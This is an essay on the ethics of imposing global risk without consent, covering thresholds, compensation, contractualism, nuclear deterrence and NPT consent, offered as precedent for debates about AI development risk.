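# Nuclear Deterrence, Fossil Emissions and Pathogen Research as Precedents for Imposing Global Risk Without Consent

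## When is it wrong to expose people to a risk they have not agreed to?

Nuclear arsenals, greenhouse gas emissions and experiments that make pathogens more dangerous expose people everywhere to some chance of catastrophe without their consent. Critics now make the same complaint about the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, observed that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had asked few or perhaps none of eight billion fellow humans for permission to risk their lives. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses the companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people". A common reply is that nuclear states and burners of fossil fuel have done this for decades. According to this argument from precedent, someone may impose a new risk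 because people already tolerate comparable ones. Judging the argument requires an account of when it is wrong to impose a risk without permission, which philosophers have found surprisingly hard to give.

Imposing a risk means doing something that gives other people a chance of being harmed, whether or not the harm occurs. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, starts with the example of a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping victim. The chamber is empty and the victim never learns of it, yet the player has plainly done wrong. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists five common technical meanings of "risk". The ethical debate switches between two of them: the probability of an unwanted event, and the expected loss, which is that probability multiplied by how bad the event would be.

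People accept a risk if they in fact put up with it, but a risk is acceptable only if someone can justify imposing it. People can easily accept a risk that nobody can justify. For example, a village may have lived below a badly built dam for fifty years because nobody there could afford to move. Consent might connect acceptance with justification, but some kinds of consent are much stronger than others. People give actual consent expressly. Others infer tacit consent from a person's conduct, such as staying in the village, and attribute hypothetical consent to a person because agreeing would be reasonable.

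### The problem of paralysis

A rule against imposing any risk on people without their actual consent would forbid nearly everything. Drivers endanger every pedestrian along their route without asking them. Even making toast, in Smith's example, carries a chance on the order of one in billions of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. If everyone has a right against all risks they have not consented to, and nobody may ever override that right, ordinary life is impermissible.

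The same difficulty applies to whole technologies. Häggström considers borrowing informed consent from medicine, but finds that giving every affected person a veto would amount to banning any project that affects many people, and would have stopped most of the technical progress that made societies rich. Following Hansson, he holds that anything weaker than a veto is not informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out. As a fallback, he proposes a collective decision through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it. This would be a kind of actual consent, but it would still expose outvoted citizens and everyone in other countries to the risk.

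### Drawing a threshold

Smith gives two reasons to think the problem can't be fixed by limiting the right to risks above a certain level. Such a limit would exclude the risk from making toast but include the risk from Russian roulette.

Suppose that exposing someone to a risk of death infringes their rights only if the risk is above a threshold of 1 in 500,000. A man puts one bullet into one of 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at someone's head for fun. The chance of death is 1 in 600,000, so on this view he has infringed no right. Yet a bystander could rightly use force to stop him, but not to stop a man making toast, which also exposes others to a small risk.

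The other problem with a threshold is that a polluter could avoid infringing anyone's rights by spreading a risk over more people, even when that makes it more likely that someone is harmed. Someone with toxic waste might dump it in a pond, where it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of poisoning a single neighbour, or in a river, where each of a million people downstream faces a one-in-a-million chance. Dumping it in the river is far more dangerous, with a more than 60 percent chance of poisoning somebody. But if the threshold lies between the two individual risks, only dumping in the pond infringes a right.

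Making the threshold stricter for worse harms does not help with either case, since the expected loss to each person stays small. It is also unclear where the number should come from. Without an argument for one level over another, people can only choose the threshold that gives the verdicts they already wanted. A threshold must also specify which activity it covers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would tolerate a 2 percent chance of human extinction from AI development, because so much else threatens to destroy us and AI might save us from it. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent chance, extinction would become more likely than survival by the thirty-fifth release.

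Smith himself keeps a threshold but changes what it measures. He calls an outcome risky if it would be a normal result of the act, one that needs no special explanation. The bullet has to be in some chamber, so however many revolvers are on the table, the victim's death would need no more explaining than any set of winning lottery numbers. A fatal toaster fire would need a good deal of explaining: faulty wiring, a gas leak, a man who had fallen asleep. This separates the two cases, but it seems to work less well for road traffic. Each fatal crash has its own special explanation, so on Smith's account no pedestrian faces a high risk. It follows that there is no high risk of anyone being killed, even though everyone knows that some pedestrians will die next year.

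### Paying for the damage

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick treats rights as a boundary around each person. He asks why we should not allow every act that crosses this boundary, provided that whoever crosses it pays full compensation afterwards, and why we should not forbid every such act that lacks the victim's prior consent.

Robert Nozick's main argument against allowing people to harm others whenever they compensate them is that some harms cause fear in advance. People who hear that a stranger may break their arm during the coming month will dread it, even if they are promised $500 above full compensation. They would not dread a stranger taking their car that month if they knew every inconvenience would be made good. A system that allowed arm-breaking with compensation would frighten many people whose arms are never broken, and they would receive nothing.

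The argument against forbidding all such acts is that people cannot always get consent first. Sometimes nobody knows in advance who the victim will be, or finding out would cost more than the act is worth. So people may perhaps act without asking, if they compensate the victims, when the act spreads no fear and asking first is impossible or very expensive. Nozick admits that he has no precise rule for which acts qualify.

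Global risks are a poor fit for Nozick's case for permitting risks with compensation. Negotiating with eight billion people is certainly expensive. Whether the risk spreads fear depends on the case, and Nozick allows that a low enough probability may remove the fear. But he also notes that some injuries, most clearly death, cannot be compensated. He sees a further problem when many people each add a small risk, because each act may be too unlikely to hurt anyone to cause alarm even though the combined risk is alarming. Banning every such act would be needlessly strict, and choosing which to permit takes a central authority that can decide, for instance, that running trains is valuable enough to allow and compulsory Russian roulette is not. Nozick, who wanted to derive as much as possible from individual rights, concedes that risk poses "serious problems" for the project.

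### A right that good reasons can outweigh

One might doubt that a mere chance of harm can infringe a right. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) recounts an argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry. Suppose that a quarter of the men who breathe a certain toxin at work fall seriously ill. If the world is deterministic, each man either has the bodily traits that make the toxin dangerous or lacks them. The 25 percent describes the group and our ignorance about its members, not the condition of any one man. Perry concludes that a risk is not a harm, but that imposing one can still wrong people, because they have an interest in the security of their more basic interest in staying unharmed. John Oberdiek agrees with this conclusion but rejects Perry's argument for it. Smith cites Oberdiek for the idea that being put at risk diminishes a person's autonomy.

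McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, accepts the right in its widest form, against every risk however small, and escapes paralysis by denying that rights are absolute. If you are away on holiday and I suddenly need a little of a drug you own to save my life, I may take it, though you have a right that I not do so and I owe you compensation afterwards. In a distinction due to Judith Jarvis Thomson, I have infringed your right without violating it, because I had sufficient reason. The heavier the burden on the person who holds the right, the greater the good must be. For the size of the burden McCarthy borrows a rule from decision theory, multiplying each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results:

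burden = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …

If a risk is weighed by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size, a 10 percent chance of a ten-unit harm weighs the same as a 1 percent chance of a hundred-unit harm. Very little good is enough to justify the risks of everyday activities. Speeding requires a much stronger reason, such as a critically injured passenger, and in normal circumstances nothing would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation.

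This view gets many cases right, but if making toast infringes the neighbours' rights, and wanting toast is reason enough to infringe them, those rights offer little protection. Weighing risk against benefit also fails to separate two acts that most people want to separate. McCarthy imagines a Sunday drive, taken purely for pleasure, that puts a one-in-a-million risk of death on Jones, who lives by the road. Someone else gets exactly the same pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones with a million-chamber gun. McCarthy suggests that the roulette player intends the risk, while the driver merely foresees it. Smith answers with a good counterexample, in which a man whose toaster is broken plays the same roulette because a third party offers him a slice of toast for doing so. He wants only the toast and has no wish to endanger anyone, but that hardly makes his act better.

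Compensation also raises a problem. If an infringement creates a debt even when no harm follows, every driver owes something to every household along the road, and the problem of paralysis returns. If only actual harm creates the debt, people who were put at risk but escaped harm get nothing for the infringement of their rights. Steigleder tries to restore some balance by recognizing rights on both sides. Everyone has a right not to bear risks that others impose without sufficient reasons, and everyone has, within limits, a right to do things that endanger others, since a general ban would destroy their freedom. This is a sensible description of the conflict, but how it applies depends mostly on what counts as "sufficient reasons".

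### Justifying the risk to each person

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes T. M. Scanlon's contractualism as the moral theory that an act is right only if it falls under a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Individuals may object only on their own behalf, so their complaints cannot be added together. On this view, we ought to save one person from death before sparing any number of people a headache, whereas for a utilitarian the choice would depend on the number of headaches.

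When outcomes are uncertain, the theory has two versions. In an example by Johann Frick, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. The first vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death, independently of the others, so about a thousand children will die. On the "ex post" version, complaints depend on the outcome. Some child will almost certainly die, and that child's complaint is far stronger than a complaint about a paralysed leg, so the first vaccine should be chosen. Frick defends the "ex ante" version, on which complaints depend on each person's prospects before anyone acts. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine is worth 9.99 to every child and the first only 8. Parents who each cared only about their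 own child would all choose the second. This comes close to hypothetical consent. Scanlon, who began with the ex post version, found it persuasive enough to change his position, and he credited Frick.

Rüger finds the argument seductive but rejects it. In one case, a villain holds twenty-six hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and the rest of heavy glass. You must choose whether he fires at the ordinary box, killing Zeta inside it, or at all the others, leaving twenty-five people disfigured, each at 9.5 on the same scale. Any contractualist would save Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the ordinary one, every hostage has better prospects if the villain fires at that box (about 9.62 against 9.52). On Frick's view, you ought then to let him kill whoever is inside. It is hard to believe that making the boxes opaque could change what you ought to do.

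James, in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), describes the choice between the two versions as a dilemma. Counting actual outcomes makes it hard to justify the risks that most public policy creates, while counting only prospects makes contractualism start to look like ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds the objection that the ex ante version cannot explain why the victims of a permitted risk should receive compensation. If the only complaint is about prospects, justifying the risk presumably answers it before anyone gets hurt.

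### One in a million, three times over

In each of the following three cases, every person exposed has a one-in-a-million chance of dying. In the first, one stranger is exposed. In the second, eight billion people are exposed independently of one another, so about 8,000 die, give or take a couple of hundred. In the third, a single event with a one-in-a-million chance of happening would kill all eight billion. The expected number of deaths is again 8,000, the figure Häggström gives for an AI model with that chance of exterminating humanity, but by far the most likely number is zero.

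| Account | One stranger | Eight billion separate risks | One event for everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute right against all risk | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Right only against risks above a threshold higher than one in a million | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Compensation afterwards | At best, payment to one family | At best, payment to about 8,000 families | Nobody left to pay or to receive payment |
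| Right that good reasons can outweigh | One slight infringement | Eight billion slight infringements | Eight billion slight infringements |
| Ex ante contractualism | One slight complaint | Slight complaints only | Slight complaints only |
| Ex post contractualism | One slight complaint | Full complaints from near-certain victims | Slight complaints only |
| Adding up expected deaths | A millionth of a death | 8,000 deaths | 8,000 deaths |

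Five of these accounts treat the last two columns alike. Smith's account probably does too, since it depends on how death would come about and not on how many people are exposed. On that account, all three versions infringe rights if a random device decides the outcome, and none does if death would require a string of unusual failures.

The two accounts that distinguish the single event from the 8,000 scattered deaths disagree about which is harder to justify. The compensation account finds the single event harder to justify, because no one would be left to collect if the world ended. Ex post contractualism finds the scattered deaths harder to justify.

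Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, found this last result in a smaller example. A government can avert a disaster in one of two ways. Either Bob Johnson, a man in Florida, loses a leg, or each of forty million Californians faces a one-in-forty-million risk of death. Suppose first that a roulette wheel will pick exactly one Californian to die. Under ex post contractualism, that victim has a full complaint against death, which outweighs Bob Johnson's complaint against losing a leg. Now suppose instead that the danger is a gas with a one-in-forty-million chance of turning toxic and killing all of them. The expected loss is still one life, but because the Californians will all live or all die, even the worst-off among them has only a complaint against death discounted to one in forty million. Bob Johnson's complaint outweighs that, so the theory permits the government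 to expose California to the gas. Ex post contractualists could insist that equal expected losses deserve equal treatment, but then they would have to add up forty million tiny complaints, which their theory is meant to forbid.

Steuwer takes this as a reason to drop the ex post version and ask whether the victims' fate is already settled. If a hidden gene determines which 8,000 people will die, each of them faces certain death and has a full complaint, even though nobody can name them, but if pure chance will pick them later, each person has at most a slight one. This approach is attractive for toxins and vaccines but harder to apply to a danger that everyone shares. Häggström recalls that before the first nuclear test in July 1945, Manhattan Project physicists checked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They reported that this was very unlikely and that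 further work was highly desirable. Physics had already settled the answer, so either everyone alive was perfectly safe or everyone was certain to die, and no description of a person could have distinguished those who would die from those who would not.

Most of the table also counts the death of everyone as eight billion individual deaths and nothing more. People who would lose their families and descendants at the same moment may reasonably think they would lose more than their own lives, and an account based on individual complaints could include that further loss. Counting future people raises the total much more. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom of 10¹⁶ future humans on this planet, which turns a one-in-a-million chance of extinction into ten billion expected deaths. Häggström has some sympathy with this approach, but he notes that decision theorists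 still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. He has also come to think the approach is an impractical detour in arguments about AI, since the people in danger include everyone now alive.

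## Can nuclear deterrence be justified to the people it endangers?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat works only if the adversary believes that someone might carry it out, even though doing so could bring destruction on the state that made it. Weiner (2023) explains that the American strategist Thomas Schelling addressed this problem with what he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". The final decision is partly out of the state's hands because a crisis may escalate whatever either side wants, so the state does not have to convince anyone that it would calmly choose catastrophe.

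Nuclear weapons deter nobody if they can never be used, but the easier they are to use, the more likely it is that someone will use them, on purpose or by accident. Nye (2023) calls this the usability paradox in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*. Deterrence depends on this danger, so a nuclear state can reduce it but cannot remove it and still deter. Driving is different, because the danger to pedestrians is a side effect and drivers would lose nothing if it disappeared.

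Three groups of people bear this danger. Civilians in the adversary's country would die in the retaliation. Citizens of the deterring state get whatever protection the threat provides, but they would die if deterrence failed or an accident started a war. People in countries outside the conflict could die of fallout, or of famine if smoke and dust blocked the sun. In *Nuclear Deterrence*, Rendall (2021) holds that most of the damage from a major nuclear war would fall on third parties, including people not yet born.

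### The case for making the threat

Defenders of deterrence think that refusing to make the threat would be the greater wrong. New Paradigms Forum's *Russia, China, and the Challenges of Asymmetry in Nuclear Ethics* describes deterring nuclear war as a moral imperative, and giving up the means to do so as rather immoral while aggressive states have nuclear weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) objects to critics who dwell on the horrors of nuclear war, because knowing how terrible a war would be does not tell us how to prevent it. Nye credits deterrence with contributing to the longest period without war between great powers in about four hundred years. The leaders of August 1914 might have kept the peace if they had foreseen that by 1918 tens of millions would be dead and four empires destroyed. Nuclear weapons let today's leaders foresee how destructive a war would be.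 However, we cannot know whether the great powers would have stayed at peace without these weapons, because we have only one history to examine.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka worked out what would have to be true for the threat to be right. Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, defines a "special deterrent situation" as one in which a defender reasonably and correctly believes four things:

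1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack, the defender must probably intend to retaliate against innocent people if the attack comes. A bluff would probably fail.
2. This intention would very probably prevent the attack.
3. The harms at stake are very large, and weighing them by their probabilities substantially favours having the intention.
4. If the attack came anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

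The fourth condition may seem odd, but it makes more sense in the case of a nation that a surprise attack has already destroyed. Retaliating would punish the attacker's leaders and stop them from dominating the world afterwards. It would also kill millions of innocent people in the attacking country and elsewhere, and it might cause human extinction.

In such a situation it would be wrong to retaliate but right to form the intention to retaliate, since only the intention prevents the attack. This contradicts the principle, which most moralists have taken for granted, that intending to do wrong is itself wrong. The principle is usually correct. If I resolve to kill my neighbour the next time he insults me, my resolve is wrong even if he never insults me again. Kavka replies that intentions formed to deter are unusual because they work by preventing the situation in which they would be carried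 out. Someone may form one without any desire to act on it.

Kavka uses a case unrelated to war to show that a person can have a reason to intend an act but no reason to carry it out. Someone will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you very sick for a day. The money gives you a strong reason to form the intention, but once you have been paid, you have no reason to drink. If you know this in advance, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink, a difficulty Kavka accepts. In the same way, a rational and good leader could not intend to slaughter civilians when it would achieve nothing, and might have a duty to try to become a worse person who could.

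Kavka does not claim to know whether real nuclear states are in a special deterrent situation. Possessing the weapons may be enough to deter, whatever anyone intends. The third condition matters most for people in neutral countries because it adds up harms and benefits without regard to who receives them. A neutral citizen's life counts as much as anyone else's, but if the total favours deterrence, that citizen has no further complaint.

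### The ban on wrongful intentions

Other critics keep the principle about intentions and reject deterrence. McMahan (1985) sets out their argument in *Deterrence and Deontology*. It would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways that deterrence requires states to threaten, because doing so would deliberately kill civilians or do harm out of proportion to any good. It is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do what it would be wrong to do. Deterrence requires that intention. They conclude that deterrence is wrong even if nobody ever fires a weapon.

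McMahan also opposes deterrence, but he thinks this argument fails. If the ban on such intentions is not absolute, good enough consequences can outweigh it, and defenders will say that peace and freedom are good enough. If the ban is absolute, running a successful deterrent is as wrong as burning cities, which even people who use the argument do not seem to believe. In a 1983 pastoral letter, the Catholic bishops of the United States condemned the intention to kill innocent people as part of a strategy of deterrence. Yet they conditionally accepted deterrence and did not call for their country to disarm alone, though they would never have accepted burning cities, even conditionally.

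McMahan then imagines two countries facing the same enemy. The leaders of Sinceria intend to retaliate if attacked. The leaders of Incertia, persuaded by the argument about intentions, have not decided whether to retaliate, though they might well fire under pressure. The enemy senses their hesitation and is more likely to attack Incertia. Suppose Sinceria has a 1 percent chance of being attacked and would certainly retaliate, while Incertia has a 10 percent chance and would retaliate half the time. Incertia is then five times as likely to fire its weapons, but the argument condemns only Sinceria.

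McMahan instead proposes the principle that it is wrong, other things being equal, to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, and wrong to support a policy under which others may do it in your name. For example, a man with a violent temper who buys a gun risks killing someone, even if he does not intend to. The principle is not absolute, so the verdict on deterrence depends partly on how great the risk is and on what would happen if a state gave up its weapons.

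McMahan's principle about risk seems to explain what is troubling about deterrence better than a ban on intending to kill civilians does. It also helps people in neutral countries. Nobody aims at them, so the ban protects them only indirectly, but under McMahan's principle every wrongful death that deterrence might cause counts against it. But the principle is addressed to the citizens of a nuclear democracy, who should not want mass killing done in their name, and it does not give the people at risk a right to be asked.

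### Holding civilians hostage

The theologian Paul Ramsey compared deterrence to tying babies to the bumpers of cars so that people will drive more carefully. Doyle (2010), in *Reviving Nuclear Ethics*, reports another version, in which feuding clans keep the peace by having sharpshooters aim rifles at each other's children. Either practice might save lives, but each uses innocent people to do so. Dill and Sagan, in *Law, Ethics, and Nuclear Weapons*, cite the philosopher Steven Lee's objection that deterrence resembles hostage taking because it endangers millions of civilians to prevent actions beyond their control. E-International Relations describes hostages in Kantian terms, as pawns for ends that are not their own. A utilitarian could answer that taking hostages is permissible if it does enough good.

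Some threats do not treat people this way. *Nuclear Intentions* (Dworkin 1985) gives the example of a law that makes drunk drivers pay into a fund for people injured in road accidents. The drivers know about the law, can avoid the penalty, and have no right to do what triggers it. The same is true of a leader considering a nuclear attack, but not of a child in that leader's capital, who can do nothing to avoid the retaliation.

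The philosopher Michael Walzer defended deterrence by arguing that "we threaten evil in order not to do it". McMahan calls this absurd, because a state that gave up its nuclear weapons could not do the evil. He is right if the state's aim is to avoid doing evil itself. McMahan allows that deterrence might be the best policy if the aim is to stop anyone from using nuclear weapons, though he doubts it.

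Nye replies to Ramsey that citizens today do not suffer the anxiety that the babies in Ramsey's analogy would. This reply is weak, because the sleeping victim of Russian roulette in Smith's example feels no anxiety either, and the player still wrongs him.

Sagan (2023) takes a better approach in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*. He wants the United States to target only an adversary's armed forces and leaders, and to rule out attacks on civilians even in reprisal. Dictators may not care much about their people, but they are likely to care about their military power and their own lives. More accurate missiles and smaller warheads make this policy more practical than it was during the Cold War.

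In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Anthony Kenny asked whether any use of nuclear weapons is both morally permissible and extensive enough to deter. Kavka had doubts about milder threats meant to spare civilians. An adversary might move its most valuable military assets into cities. If the milder threat deterred less reliably, war would become more likely, and civilians might be in more danger than before. One critic told Sagan privately that reducing collateral damage would weaken deterrence. Sagan replied that damage is not collateral if a state relies on it to deter.

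People in neutral countries are not hostages in the same sense, since the threat would presumably deter just as well if fallout and famine could never reach them. But if fear of a worldwide famine helps restrain leaders, Sagan's reply applies to people in neutral countries too, and they are being used as a means of deterrence.

### Deterrence with conditions

Nye's own defence, in his 1986 book *Nuclear Ethics*, accepts deterrence on conditions taken from the just war tradition, which judges a war by its intentions, means and consequences. He gave five maxims:

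- Self-defence is a just but limited cause.
- Never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons.
- Minimize harm to innocent people.
- Reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term.
- Reduce reliance on nuclear weapons over time.

He kept all five in 2023, along with ten practical steps such as improving communication in crises and pursuing arms control. He recognized that Russia had made nuclear threats over Ukraine, that China had become a rival, and that cyberattacks could interfere with the command of nuclear forces, but he thought the basic dilemma was the same. He thought the United States should have promised in the 1990s never to use nuclear weapons first. By 2023 he thought any such change had to depend on its effect on America's allies.

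The last two maxims are essential, because a constant risk adds up. Nye cites a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent this year, and that every year states reduce it to 80 percent of what it was the year before. The chance that war ever happens is then about 5 percent:

1% + 0.8% + 0.64% + … = 5%

Nye says we can live moral lives with that probability of nuclear war. If the chance stayed at 1 percent a year, war would be more likely than not within seventy years. Dill and Sagan describe an emerging arms race among the United States, Russia and China, so it is far from clear that states are meeting Nye's condition.

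Rohlfing (2023), in *The Myth of “Just” Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that deterrence fails every one of Nye's maxims, which she thinks are excellent. To make a threat credible, states have to build nuclear weapons, choose targets and rehearse launches, as they would with normal weapons. Opponents object that steps to lower the risk, such as deep reductions or taking missiles off high alert, would weaken deterrence. Rohlfing also questions whether self-defence can be just if it might destroy the societies of countries that are not fighting. She asks for a system that carries no risk of civilization collapsing, though it may carry other risks.

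Her alternative is a ban on nuclear weapons, enforced by strict international control of the technology. Scholars dispute whether this would be safer. Schelling thought that in a world without nuclear weapons, states would race to rebuild them in any crisis, and the first to succeed could use them without fear of retaliation. Sagan answers that states with strong conventional forces could still retaliate. Rohlfing makes a good case that deterrence violates Nye's conditions, but this does not settle which policy would endanger people less.

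### People outside the quarrel

Self-defence explains why a state may threaten an attacker, but it is much harder to see how it could justify endangering someone in a third country. Dworkin mentions three possible explanations of the right to use force in self-defence: attackers forfeit their right not to be harmed, the person at fault should lose when someone must, or everyone gains from an agreement that permits defensive force. The first two do not apply to neutrals, who have attacked nobody and are not at fault. Only the third could apply to them, and it is a form of hypothetical consent.

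Dworkin's own discussion shows that bystanders are an awkward case. He imagines two devices that can each turn back half of all incoming missiles. One sends them to the enemy's cities, while the other returns each missile to its launch site, which may be near a city. Dworkin allows only the second, because its operator does not need civilians to be in danger and the device would work just as well if the enemy moved its launch sites to a desert. He says his position also commits him to permitting the second device if it bounced the missiles onto Switzerland, since the aggressor's civilians are no more to blame for the attack than the Swiss are.

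That is consistent but hard to accept. Elsewhere Dworkin asks whether someone who may throw a grenade back at an attacker may also throw it into the house of the attacker's neighbour. Few people would say yes, and from the Swiss point of view, deflecting a missile onto Switzerland looks much the same.

Another possible justification is that bystanders can expect to gain from deterrence, though Dworkin doubts this on both empirical and moral grounds. The argument for it is that great-power wars also hurt neutral countries, by cutting off trade and spreading across borders, and that deterrence makes these wars rarer. But a conventional war mostly kills people in the countries that fight it, whereas a large nuclear war could starve people who had nothing to do with it. A farmer in Paraguay may therefore face a new danger to her own life in exchange for greater safety that goes mostly to other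 people. Rendall concludes that continued reliance on large arsenals is indefensible. This leaves open whether a state could justify a much smaller arsenal that could do less damage to the rest of the world.

In Kavka's view, a practice is justified if the gains to some groups sufficiently outweigh the losses to others, even if some of the people it puts at risk don't benefit. We quarantine people with contagious diseases without showing that they gain from it, and we allow private cars without showing that people who never drive are better off. If dynamite is about to explode in your room, you may throw it out the window, even though it could injure someone passing by.

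These comparisons are imperfect. People in quarantine are themselves a danger to others. People who do not drive still live under a government that sets speed limits, and they can vote for stricter ones. The dynamite case is the closest, because the passer-by is innocent and has no say, but it involves a sudden emergency, whereas nuclear states have had decades to look for an alternative. And even if throwing dynamite at one stranger to save your family is excusable, throwing it at a crowd may not be.

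### Consent at home

Elaine Scarry, a professor of aesthetics at Harvard, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* that even the citizens of a nuclear democracy, who elect the government that makes the threat, have lost their say over it. In Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy*, she explained that the American constitution put two brakes on war. Congress had to declare it, and the population had to fight it. Soldiers could stop a war by refusing to fight. Winston Churchill, for example, complained that soldiers would not let him intervene in Russia after the First World War.

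Nuclear weapons let one person kill as many people as a whole army could. An aide follows the US president with a briefcase for ordering a launch from anywhere, and an incoming attack would leave no time for Congress to debate. Richard Nixon told reporters in 1974 that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. Elaine Scarry concludes that the United States had to choose between its nuclear weapons and its democracy, and that "we got rid of Congress and the citizens."

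She adds that citizens know too little to give meaningful consent. Presidents are known to have considered using nuclear weapons on nine occasions, and the public knew about only one at the time, the Cuban missile crisis. It learned of the others thirty or forty years later. In a 2004 poll, most Americans estimated that their country had 200 nuclear weapons, when it had thousands.

*Bomb Control*, a review of Scarry's book in Issues in Science and Technology, raises several objections. Political thought has long allowed one person to act alone to save the state, as the Roman Republic did by providing for a dictator in emergencies. Congress has delegated to the president the authority to respond quickly, and presidents have informally consulted congressional leaders when there was time. Scarry reads the right to bear arms as giving all citizens a share in decisions about the country's arsenal,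 but its drafters were thinking of rifles and cannon. Her choice between the constitution and the bomb also overlooks how far nuclear states have already cut their arsenals, from a total of over 60,000 warheads in the late 1980s to about 10,000 by 2015.

The reviewer's most useful point is that the need for haste is avoidable. A president has only minutes to decide because land-based missiles might be destroyed before they could be fired. If those missiles came off high alert, the president could spend hours or days consulting others, because submarines could still retaliate. This weakens Scarry's claim that nuclear weapons and democratic control can never coexist, although more time to consult Congress would not by itself require the president to obey it.

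Scarry's argument also applies better to launching the weapons than to possessing them. Congress approves funding for the arsenal every year, and voters can replace its members. McMahan holds that citizens who support deterrence authorize their leaders to use the weapons under certain conditions. If so, those citizens have given some consent to the policy, but not to the particular decision that might kill them.

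Other nuclear states may be further from consent than the United States. Sagan describes Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un as dictators who surround themselves with yes-men and can make nuclear decisions alone. Their citizens cannot object through an election. Even if Scarry's reforms succeeded completely, only Americans would gain a vote, and the farmer in Paraguay would still have no representative when Congress debated a launch.

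## Have states without nuclear weapons accepted the risk?

A farmer in Paraguay has no say in what the US Congress does, but her own government can take a position on nuclear weapons. Since the 1960s, governments without nuclear weapons have signed treaties about other states' arsenals, voted on those arsenals in the UN General Assembly and argued about them before the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The best evidence that they have accepted the danger is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which nearly every state has joined. *Just and Unjust Proliferation* (Bass, 2020) calls the treaty the closest thing to a global statement about the spread of these weapons.

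### The bargain of 1968

The treaty divides its members into two classes. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. All other members promise not to make or receive them, and let inspectors check that they are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses. In exchange, they keep the right to develop nuclear energy, and Article VI obliges every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament.

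In *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the International Court of Justice counted 191 states that had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

The American judge Stephen Schwebel argued for treating this as acceptance in the *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel*, written when the ICJ considered nuclear weapons in 1996. He pointed out that everyone knew in 1968, and again in 1995, that the five states kept thousands of nuclear weapons ready to fire and said openly that they might use them. So if the members recognized that the five could lawfully possess the weapons until disarmament, he reasoned, they cannot have thought that every threat or use was unlawful. British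 lawyers made the same argument to the ICJ.

This is a good argument about what the members believed the law to be, but a weaker argument that they consented to the danger. The five arsenals already existed, and a government that refused to sign would not have removed any warheads. It could, however, influence how many more states built them. In 1963 John F. Kennedy worried that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Suppose that five households on a street keep explosives in their cellars, and the other households sign an agreement that nobody else will do so and that the five will negotiate about getting rid of theirs. The neighbours have made the street safer than it might have been, but if the explosives went off, it would be odd to say that they had agreed to the risk.

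The 1995 extension is better evidence of acceptance, since the members made the treaty permanent while the arsenals were still large, although by then they could have insisted on a time limit or a timetable for disarmament. That April, the five nuclear states promised not to use nuclear weapons against members without them. All except China made an exception for a member that joined a nuclear state in attacking them or their allies. The promises cover nuclear attacks on these members, but not starvation caused by a war between two nuclear states.

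Any acceptance by the members was conditional, and they dispute whether the nuclear states have met the conditions. The arsenals are far smaller than in the late 1980s. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor, and in November the president of the General Assembly, Khalilur Rahman, said the global stockpile was likely to grow. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) also reported that the latest conference to review the NPT was the third in a row to end without consensus. The nuclear states can reply that Article VI sets no deadline and applies to all members. The other members have stayed in the treaty, but not necessarily because they are content. A member that left in protest would be free to build a bomb and would encourage its neighbours to do the same, which would not help a government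 that objects to nuclear weapons.

### Taking the question to court

By the 1990s some of these governments wanted a court to rule on whether nuclear weapons were lawful. *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026), by International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), traces the idea to the World Court Project, a campaign led by groups of lawyers, peace activists and doctors, including IPPNW itself. The World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion in 1993, but the judges held that the question lay outside the WHO's remit. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and the court issued an opinion.

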